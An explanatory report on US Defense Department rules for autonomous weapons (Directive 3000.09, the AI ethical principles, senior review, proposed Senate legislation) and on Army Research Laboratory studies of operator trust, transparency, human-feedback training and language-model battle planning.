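# The US Army Research Laboratory and Military Policy on Autonomous Weapons and AI Ethics

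## What the Army Research Laboratory does and what the rules on autonomous weapons require

The Army Research Laboratory (ARL) is the US Army's only laboratory for fundamental research, which seeks new scientific knowledge before there is a particular product to build. As of 2026, it is part of the Combat Capabilities Development Command (DEVCOM). Its mission is to use this research to speed "disruptive technologies" to the Army, and it links the military, universities and industry.

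ARL divides its work into eleven fields, which it calls competencies, ranging from quantum electronics and extreme materials to weapons sciences. Much of the work has little to do with autonomy. The laboratory's news for November 2026, for example, included a 3D-printed engine that burns heavy fuel and a microgrid that went to an exercise in the Philippines. The most relevant field here is Humans in Complex Systems, which studies how soldiers rely on machines and direct them. The Defense Department, not ARL, sets policy on autonomous weapons, and that policy binds ARL, the rest of the Army and the other services. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Officials outside ARL decide whether to send an autonomous weapon to the troops.

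### What the directive covers

The main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), here called "the directive". Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the current one in January 2023. According to Lawfare, some department leaders had mistaken the first version's review process for a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous systems at all. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Neither version bans autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects "a number of news reports" on this point.

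The definitions depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is legally a kind of autonomous weapon, though in everyday talk it falls between the two. It selects its own targets, but an operator can intervene and stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

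A "specific target group" is a particular set of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks, and not a type of target, such as a model of tank. A soldier who sends a weapon against that formation has selected the target, but if the soldier sends it against any tank of a certain type, the weapon makes the selection and is therefore autonomous. "Fire and forget" homing missiles count as semi-autonomous as long as crews use them in a way that makes it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on.

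The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous, and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. The exclusion of unarmed platforms matters most for a research laboratory, since much work on robots involves no weapon.

### What it requires of a weapon

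Under the directive's central standard, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive gives no measure of "appropriate". A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls the term flexible and states that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context. The appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

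The Congressional Research Service reads the standard as requiring broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who understands a weapon, judges the area suitable and releases it for two hours may satisfy the standard without approving any individual shot. Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told reporters that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A human "in the loop" usually means one who selects the targets, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. But the directive also allows weapons with more autonomy and sets out a procedure for approving them.

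The testing rules require hardware and software to go through verification and validation, which check that engineers built the system to its specification and that it suits its purpose, and then through realistic trials. The trials must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This is harder than performing well on a range, because an enemy who learns that a targeting camera looks for a certain outline can change it.

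Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour and confirm that programmers can quickly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new data. If the software changes after the first operational tests, the changes must be tested to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features.

The rules also require a weapon to complete its engagements within a period, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. In practice, somebody has to state the limits in a form that the weapon can check, and the weapon must detect when it is about to exceed them. Obtaining more input also requires a working radio link, which an enemy will try to jam, and if the link fails, the weapon must end the engagement.

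For the human-machine interface, the directive lays down that it must:

- be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing which actions are theirs and which the system will take
- give transparent feedback on the status of the system
- provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The relevant personnel must be able to inspect, audit and explain the technologies and data sources behind an autonomous weapon, to a degree that fits the possible consequences of a mistake. The Secretary of the Army must ensure that Army weapons meet these requirements and that the Army certifies that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment. The definition of "failure" includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" as well as jamming, decoys and coding errors, so the operator is part of the safety case. Reducing failures means lowering the risk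 of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission.

These requirements all concern design and proof, and almost none sets a numerical standard. The directive doesn't specify how quickly or how often an operator must notice a wrong target. Instead, it has the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversee research priorities, including new test methods and "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons.

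### The five AI ethical principles

Many of these weapons will contain AI, and for them a second set of standards applies. The Secretary of Defense adopted five AI ethical principles in a memorandum of 21 February 2020, and the directive reproduces them:

- **Responsible.** Personnel will exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
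- **Equitable.** The department will take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities".
- **Traceable.** Relevant personnel will have an appropriate understanding of the technology, of how developers made it and of how it operates. This includes methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.
- **Reliable.** AI will have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department will test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
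- **Governable.** The department will engineer AI to do its intended job while being able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and will be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

The directive requires the design, development, deployment and use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow the principles. In the senior review, officials must confirm that plans exist for following them and, later, that the weapon's use will comply. The wording of the principles covers more than weapons, so they also apply to an unarmed robot that runs on AI, even though the directive does not.

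Like the human-judgment standard, the five principles don't specify what counts as compliance, and two of them rely on the word "appropriate". The department was aware of this problem. The directive assigns the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements".

### The senior review

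Every weapon in the US forces goes through ordinary testing and legal review. Some autonomous weapons need a further approval from the top of the department, once before formal development and again before fielding. The service that wants the weapon first has to establish whether it needs this senior review at all. Four uses are exempt:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
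2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks, firing only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people). They may protect fixed installations with personnel, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board.
3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that fire only at materiel in order to defend deployed vehicles or vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous.
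4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming.

A service that relies on an exemption should record its reasons before formal development and again before fielding. If it is unsure whether a weapon needs review, it can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which is made up of officials from the policy, legal, testing, technology and military staffs.

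If no exemption fits, the service sends its request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. Three officials must approve it, with the working group's support. The two approvals involve different officials and require different kinds of evidence.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
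| Human judgment | The design has the capabilities that commanders and operators need | Demonstrations have shown that the system, interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance and shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour in time |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in data, use and surroundings |
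| AI ethical principles | Plans exist for keeping to them | Deployment and use will keep to them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

At the first approval, the officials also check the limits on time and area, and whether the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later change substantially.

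In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials involved may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the whole procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver, to notify it within 30 days of any change to the directive, and to report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The public is told much less. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that in January 2023 the Pentagon would not tell campaigners how it had used the review.

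### One robot, four answers

Suppose the Army has a ground robot about the size of a small car. It drives itself, and its software can recognise vehicles and aircraft in camera images.

In its first form, the robot carries no weapon and scouts a road, so the directive does not apply. The robot may choose its route, decide what to look at and label an object as a tank, and the directive requires neither senior review nor testing against a clever enemy. If its labels go straight to a gun somewhere else, the gun is a weapon system with an autonomous function and the directive covers it, but the text does not make clear how much of the robot is also covered.

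If the Army mounts a machine gun on the robot, an operator could mark one vehicle on the video and order the robot to fire, while the software tracks the vehicle, aims and times the shot. Used this way, the robot is a semi-autonomous weapon. All the rules on design, testing and interface apply to it, but under the first exemption it does not need the senior review. It loses that exemption if the developers include an autonomous mode, in which the robot chooses its own targets, even if they expect operators to use that mode rarely.

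In its third job, the robot stands at the edge of a base with soldiers in it and shoots down incoming drones. Too many drones arrive too fast for anyone to mark each one, so the robot selects targets and fires while an operator watches with a stop control. It is now an autonomous weapon, but the second exemption still exempts it from senior review if every condition is met. The targets must be drones and not the people who launched them. The operator must also be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, which depends on human attention and reaction time as well as the stop control.

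The third exemption, added in 2023, would cover the same robot if it were protecting itself or a convoy of driverless trucks. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the exemption made an armed robot dog easier to develop.

Finally, the Army wants to send the robot forward to find and destroy enemy vehicles that it selects itself. No exemption covers this use. Having an operator watch the robot does not exempt it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. Telling it to attack a certain model of vehicle does not exempt it either, because a model is not a specific target group. The robot therefore needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. A commander who already has the base-defence version cannot send it on such attacks without specific approval, because the directive requires that approval for any use or modification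 that takes a weapon outside its exemption.

The third and fourth cases may involve identical hardware and nearly identical software, but the procedure differs because the intended use has changed.

### Why most laboratory research comes before the review

The first approval comes before "formal development", which the directive defines as starting at Milestone B for a major programme. Milestone B is the decision that moves a project from maturing technology and reducing risk to engineering a product. For smaller programmes, formal development starts after the preliminary design review at the end of the technology maturation phase. Fundamental research is mostly finished, or has moved elsewhere, by then. "Fielding" also excludes laboratory work, since it means operational use and not "testing, exercises, or experiments".

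ARL could therefore study how a robot should choose targets, build a demonstrator and try it with soldiers without a senior review. If the demonstrator carried a weapon, the directive's general policy would still apply, because it covers the design and testing of weapon systems from the start. Researchers would normally begin with an unarmed robot or a simulation, and the policy would not apply to either.

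Leaving early research out of the review does little to weaken it as a check on dangerous weapons reaching the battlefield, because no autonomous weapon can go from a laboratory to the troops without passing the review, qualifying for an exemption or obtaining a waiver. But it means the review comes late to influence design. By Milestone B, engineers have usually decided what the operator sees, how the machine indicates uncertainty and how to divide work between the operator and the machine, and these choices determine how much human judgment is possible.

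The officials also depend on early research for evidence. At the first approval, they must verify that a design lets operators exercise appropriate judgment, but there is no finished weapon to test. They can rely only on what is already known about how people work with machines of that kind. ARL's research on how soldiers supervise robots produces this sort of knowledge, although the directive does not give ARL a role in the approval by name.

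### The rewrite that is due

The text described so far may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which deals with AI across the military and intelligence agencies, gave the Secretary of War (its term for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. President Trump signed it on 5 June 2026, according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so the deadline fell on 3 September.

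No revised text had appeared publicly by early December 2026, three months after it was due. The department may have finished one without releasing it, since it must notify Congress of a change but does not have to publish it. Until a new version comes out, the January 2023 directive is the one to use.

The memorandum gives some idea of the direction. It aims mainly for faster adoption, in line with the department's AI strategy of January 2026. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines each term. Controllability, for instance, means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". Agencies must prioritize research on all four qualities, a requirement that encourages laboratory research more clearly than anything in the directive. The update must respect the chain of command, but the memorandum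 does not use the phrase "human judgment", and it does not require the department to keep or drop the old standard. The definitions of autonomous weapons are also in dispute. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a more modest update.

### The Senate's proposed law

A directive is internal policy, which the department can rewrite or waive. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing the review process into law in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The draft keeps the words "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The second phrase also appears in the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that the committee drew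 on.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's text is meant to specify what human judgment requires in practice. Operators would have to be able to supervise weapons and intervene or stop them, with a fail-safe that restores manual control. Weapons would also have to supply enough data for monitoring and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The department would run a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its operational test office would have to confirm that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, in the same year that the Pentagon's budget request cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

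The draft would ban the military outright from using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment, or to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The committee was not trying to hold autonomous weapons back, since the same text urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and the bill would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The department is already organising an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

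The list of features improves on the directive because an inspector can check whether a weapon keeps a record of its target selections. It still does not specify how much judgment is enough, and NOTUS noted that the text does not describe what that judgment would look like. The committee drew mainly on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (U.S. Senate, 2026). Under that bill, the Secretary would categorize each weapon by the level of human judgment needed to limit the risks to personnel and civilians, though someone would still have to define the levels.

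None of this was law in early December 2026. By 15 October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's was still in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A week later the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to include such rules, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. No final text of the bill was public by early December, and it was unclear whether the committee's provisions would be in it.

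## What the laboratory's research says about trust, human control and moral choice

Soon after the Defense Department adopted the AI ethical principles in 2020, Stephen Russell, then chief of ARL's Information Sciences Division, said that high-level principles "can be subjective and contextual in practice", according to the trade publisher Halldale. He gave the example of responsibility, which usually requires a qualitative assessment. An organisation that wanted to check it would need quantitative controls, which Russell thought might be hard to define.

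ARL's research supplies some of the measurements that such controls would need, although the researchers did most of it for other purposes.

### Supervising Patriot

Patriot, which the Army first fielded in 1984, is an air-defence system that shoots at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in the directive's terms. John Hawley (2017), an ARL engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, tells its history in *Patriot Wars*.

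Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where it can more easily mistake one object for another, so its first users had instructions not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each step, so in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds, and the Army gained great confidence in the mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the over-reliance that automation can cause, but the developers he tried to persuade took no notice.

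During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18. These were two of the eleven engagements that Hawley counts. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Later, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The director did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire once the launchers were ready. The first available launcher fired, and its missile found no ballistic missile and hit the F-18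 instead.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published his account, blames "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commanding general at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted ARL to investigate, and Hawley led the work. Hawley concluded that people are very bad at watching a reliable machine for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment, and that organisations shouldn't rely on them to do so.

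Training was the other half of the problem. Hawley argues that a more automated system needs more skilled operators, but after 1991 the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people, on the common assumption that automation reduces the skill needed. To know when to overrule the software, operators have to understand how it reaches its decisions, and they learn this from hard cases, not from the rote drills that the Army taught. Without that understanding, they can stop the weapon but have no good basis for deciding when to do so, and it becomes "a de facto fully automated system".

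The Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong, added oversight to the decision to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they became proficient. Operational tests of new software continued to produce similar incidents, especially when events did not follow the script.

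Hawley compares the long-standing requirement that air-defence systems operate under "positive human control" to the department's rules on autonomy, citing the 2012 version of the directive. Nobody had clearly defined that phrase either. In his experience, officials would declare the requirement met when it meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

Hawley's findings also bear on the senior review, though he does not make this point. The exemptions for defensive weapons rely on an operator's supervision, the task he found people do worst. He accepts that a crew facing a mass of incoming missiles would need an automatic mode. A crew that trusts the system too little can also fail, by interfering when it should let the system work. He wants crews to have calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do in the situation.

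This is a case history by someone who had predicted the trouble, and it has no control group. Officials cannot use it to determine how many hours of training are enough. Hawley concedes that his field can predict what kinds of mistakes crews will make but is very weak at predicting when they will happen or how many there will be. Officials would need those numbers to set the "minimum threshold of risk" that the directive calls for.

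### Showing operators what the machine intends

The tactical director in 2003 did not know what the batteries would do once their launchers were ready. Jessie Chen and colleagues at ARL worked on this kind of problem. In 2014 they published the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which sorts the information a machine can show its operator into three levels.

A software agent might recommend sending a drone to search a harbour. At the first level, it displays the plan and the drone's current state. The second level adds the reasons for the plan, such as this drone being the closest one with enough fuel. The third adds the predicted outcome and how certain the prediction is, such as arrival in six minutes and a fair chance that fog will spoil the pictures.

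Chen and others tested the idea in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with the help of an agent that offered a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of the three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because the agent had not taken account of outside information such as the commander's intent, so a participant who always accepted the first choice would have been right in only five.

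Performance and trust in the agent rose with the level of transparency. Workload and response time did not increase, which was surprising because earlier research had found that the extra information made operators work harder and decide more slowly.

The increase in trust is good news here because performance improved too, which suggests that people weren't simply accepting more of what the agent offered. More trust alone would not be a benefit when the agent is wrong so often. Other experiments had mixed results. In one, seeing an agent's reasoning made operators less complacent, but further information that left them in doubt made them complacent again. In a companion experiment, the reasoning made little difference, and individual differences were notable. DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, counted only five studies that had compared levels of transparency, so the evidence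 was thin at the time.

Mercado and colleagues recommend their results to designers of mixed teams of unmanned vehicles. They don't connect the results to the directive, but the connection is fairly direct. The directive's "transparent feedback" corresponds roughly to the first of Chen's levels, and operators in this experiment did better when they also saw reasons and predictions. A programme office could test for this by showing operators a set of recommendations, some of them wrong, and counting how many they correctly accept and reject. It would have to repeat the test under the time pressure of air defence, because choosing between two search plans is much calmer than operating Patriot.

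ARL has continued to fund work in this area. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports that people's perception of an AI teammate affects how well the team performs, and that the effect shows in their behaviour and physiological responses.

### Teaching a machine by rating it

An operator who notices a mistake also needs a way to correct it. ARL's best-known work on this is *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), a method that lets a person without programming skills train a machine by watching it and rating what it does.

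The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error using a score from its environment. That can take tens of millions of video frames. Deep TAMER replaces the score with the trainer's opinion. It assumes that the trainer has some hidden standard, H, which gives a value to every action *a* in every situation *s*. A neural network builds an estimate of that standard, Ĥ, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Each time the trainer gives a rating *h*, the program adjusts the network to reduce the error

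w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

The weight *w* accounts for human reaction time. People rate an action shortly after the agent takes it, so the program applies each rating to actions from roughly 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier and gives all others a weight of zero. Two other features help the program learn from scarce ratings. Before training begins, another network learns to compress the screen images from 51,200 numbers to 100. The program also stores every rating and learns from it repeatedly.

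Warnell and colleagues tried this on the Atari game *Bowling*, which the leading methods of the time had failed to master. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents surpassed their trainers' scores after seven minutes, and by the end six of the nine played better than their trainers. Two standard reinforcement learning methods and the older version of TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time. People can evidently judge play that is better than their own. But the test covered only one game and nine trainers, and each agent was trained only to earn approval, so it would have learned a trainer's mistakes as readily as good advice.

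The successor was *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Duke University and Nicholas Waytowich of ARL. Fifty people with no special training rated agents by moving a mouse up and down a scale, and the program added these ratings to the game score. With ten minutes of feedback, the agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. A second network learned to imitate each person's ratings so that training could continue after the person left.

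That substitution raises a difficult question about human control, because the machine then follows a model of what somebody approved of earlier. Two of the Duke researchers, Ji and Chen (2025), examined how good such models are in *Pref-GUIDE*, a study done without ARL. They found that people gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different times, probably because they expected more as training went on. Comparing ratings only within five-second windows helped when the raters were the 15 with the best scores on cognitive tests. With all 50 raters, this method did slightly worse than GUIDE on one of three tasks. Pooling the judgments of all 50 worked best, and in two tasks it beat rewards that experts had designed by hand. A single soldier's corrections may therefore be an unreliable basis for a machine's behaviour, and a unit in the field cannot easily assemble 50 raters.

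Researchers outside ARL have moved from games to physical robots. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) describes robots that learned from human interventions, within 15 minutes, to navigate safely and follow a person.

According to *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025), ARL's Human Autonomy Teaming programme is building software for planning, carrying out and reviewing missions, so that soldiers can see when an autonomous system deviates and why. Brandon Perelman, who manages the programme, said it gives soldiers "the tools to correct robots' behaviors" through human-guided machine learning. The announcement included no figures on how often soldiers notice deviations or how often their corrections work.

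Perelman's description comes close to the governable principle and to the directive's requirement for software that programmers can quickly change, though ARL doesn't cite either one in its announcement. The same ability would cause a problem on a weapon, because a robot that learns from its users changes its software whenever they correct it, and each change could require new tests under the directive. Someone would have to decide which corrections are small enough to leave untested.

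### Letting a language model draft the battle plan

In the same years, ARL began to apply human guidance to whole operations. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research agenda on planning algorithms, trust and the division of roles within human-AI teams, and ways to adapt the algorithms and teams to new situations.

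In an experiment reported in *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, extracts from military doctrine, information about the mission and terrain, and a list of units. The model drafted courses of action, the Army's term for candidate plans, within seconds. A commander could then ask for changes in ordinary language and approve the result.

The researchers tested the plans in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*, where 16 friendly units had to cross a river and destroy 17 enemy units. Each version of the system produced five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. Units earned ten points for crossing a bridge or destroying an enemy, and lost ten for retreating or dying. After human feedback, the best version scored higher than the earlier AI methods but 3.4% lower than a human expert.

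It also lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because the model gave each unit one order at the start, while the expert and the other programs could adjust throughout the battle. The enemy had only fixed defensive positions and one aircraft unit on a set patrol, so the test did not include the kind of adaptive adversary that the weapons directive refers to.

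The human feedback was also artificial. To keep the comparison fair, every plan received the same two instructions, one of which told the aircraft to attack the enemy's aircraft. The experiment therefore shows that the model can follow a sensible correction, but not whether a tired commander with a few minutes to spare would notice that a plan needed one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is the obvious risk when plans arrive in seconds. Measuring it would require testing real commanders on some deliberately flawed plans. One can also infer from the Congressional Research Service's broad reading of human judgment that a planning tool affects that judgment earlier than a gunsight does.

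The Defense Department has contracted for planning tools based on language models without waiting for such a study. The contracts listed in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) include Thunderforge, which Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft began in March 2025 for war-gaming and planning at two regional commands. None of these is an ARL project. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) says that systems that follow military planning doctrine through the whole cycle are largely unexplored. *MA-Bench* (2026), which cites the ARL experiment, offers a way to measure how well language models plan operations. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so its score is of historical interest, but the question about the commander is still open.

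### Risk of injury and moral choice

ARL has also studied what people want a machine to do when any choice may hurt someone. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Celso de Melo of ARL, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch asked Americans recruited online to program a self-driving car. Five pedestrians step out in a tunnel, and the car can either hit them or swerve into the wall and endanger its driver. The researchers varied the chance of serious injury, whereas earlier studies had mostly made death certain.

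In the first experiment, with 94 people, the driver and pedestrians faced the same risk, and participants became less willing to swerve as it rose. The second, with 276 people, varied the two risks separately, and participants were more likely to swerve when the driver's risk was low and when the pedestrians' risk was high. In the third, 111 people chose the level of risk to the pedestrians at which the car should swerve. That level rose with the driver's risk but stayed below it, so participants would accept a greater risk to the driver to spare the pedestrians a smaller one.

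In the last experiment, researchers told 200 people what others had supposedly chosen. Those who believed that most people swerve were more likely to swerve themselves. Participants did not all end up protecting themselves, although some theorists had predicted that owners would, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by being selfish whatever the other does. However, nobody in the experiment was in actual danger.

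De Melo and colleagues call swerving the "utilitarian" choice, but it can lead to more expected injuries. In one combination used in the second and fourth experiments, staying on course gives each of five pedestrians a 10% chance of injury, or 0.5 expected injuries, while swerving gives the driver a 90% chance, or 0.9. The results are better read as a record of how people weigh one group's risk against another's than as a measure of moral reasoning. De Melo and colleagues decline to say which choice is right.

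In the laboratory's announcement, *Army researchers expand study of ethics, artificial intelligence* (2021), de Melo argued that Army vehicles will face situations where injury is unavoidable, and that their decisions must reflect society's ethical standards. He did not cite the directive or any of the five principles. The closest match to his argument in the policy is the senior review's check on risks to people who are not targets. The experiments suggest that a fixed rule such as "always protect bystanders" would not match what people want, and that a machine would need to estimate degrees of risk.

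The findings apply reasonably well to an Army truck driving through a town, but only partly to the use of force. A car that hits a pedestrian has failed at its job, whereas a weapon is supposed to harm its target, and people judge deliberate harm differently. *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* cites a survey in which 89% would sacrifice one person to save five in the standard trolley problem, but only 12% would push a man to his death to save the five. The law of war also allows a soldier to attack enemy combatants but not civilians, a distinction that traffic law does not make.

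The trade-off also changes because an unmanned robot has no driver. The risk a driver would bear falls instead on nearby soldiers or on the mission, and the experiments measured neither. Participants read exact percentages on a screen, while a weapon would have to estimate them from poor images of people who may be hiding or pretending to be something else. Even for driving dilemmas, *Autonomous Vehicles Enabled by the Integration of IoT, Edge Intelligence, 5G* points to growing evidence that what people say they would do differs from what they do.

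The fourth experiment raises another problem with basing a military standard on such surveys: if people's choices shift with what they believe others have chosen, soldiers' answers may depend on the habits of their unit. De Melo's team planned to study Army dilemmas next, which would at least cover the relevant situations.

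## How the Army tried to put the principles into practice, from the Carnegie Mellon task force to the 2026 strategy

ARL's experiments tested which displays and corrections help operators, but ARL was not responsible for getting the AI ethical principles into Army programmes. That was mainly the job of a small organisation in Pittsburgh, which the Army had set up a year before the principles existed.

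### The task force at Carnegie Mellon

Army Futures Command, which then ran the Army's modernisation, activated the Army AI Task Force in February 2019, according to the U.S. Army (2020). The task force had its main office at Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center in Pittsburgh. The director, Brigadier General Matthew Easley, worked near the Pentagon, and his deputy, Colonel Doug Matty, ran the Pittsburgh office. Easley told Breaking Defense that he expected fewer than 20 staff. He wanted to concentrate on a few universities instead of scattering a little money across many, as the Army normally did.

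The task force was not part of ARL, but Matty said it could build on existing relationships between Carnegie Mellon and the Defense Department that ran through ARL (Sheftick, *AI Task Force taking giant leaps forward*, 2019).

One of the first projects was software to recognise military vehicles in images. It went quickly because the robotics centre's engineers already had suitable cameras and laser sensors on their robots. Another was an application to alert helicopter crews when maintenance was due, and a third was to help personnel managers assign officers to posts. The principles apply to all three, but the directive does not, because none of them is a weapon. The equitable principle, for instance, would apply to assignment software that favoured some officers by accident. The vehicle recogniser could eventually supply targets to a weapon.

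When General John Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, announced the Pittsburgh office, he told the task force to find the Army's existing machine learning projects, build a testbed, plan how to recruit talent and review policies that might hold the technology back. His list of tasks did not include ethics. By September 2019, Matty was telling The Washington Times (2019) that ethical considerations had to run from the first concept to fielding, and that treating them as "an afterthought" would leave a gap for others to exploit. Colonel David Barnes, who taught philosophy and English at West Point, was then on a sort of sabbatical with the task force, working on AI ethics.

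The Defense Department adopted its five principles the following February. In April 2020 the Army promised to "continue to abide by" them, in a short public statement that set no test or deadline.

### The AI Integration Center

By October 2021 the task force had become the AI Integration Center, still at Carnegie Mellon. According to *Army’s Pittsburgh-based center accelerates development of AI applications* (Park, 2021), the centre's goal was to shorten acquisition so that soldiers would get AI sooner. In one case, it went from a concept to a working system in ten months. It also ran courses with the university, including an AI scholars programme.

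The centre's work followed the Army AI Strategy of 2020, which had five lines of effort. The first four were to set the conditions, develop the workforce, modernise platforms, and establish governance and partnerships. The fifth was to "ensure the ethical implementation and utilization of artificial intelligence". In April 2022 the centre took part in a two-day symposium in Pittsburgh on that subject, according to the U.S. Army's *AUSA-Pittsburgh hosts Artificial Intelligence Symposium featuring AI2C, industry* (2022).

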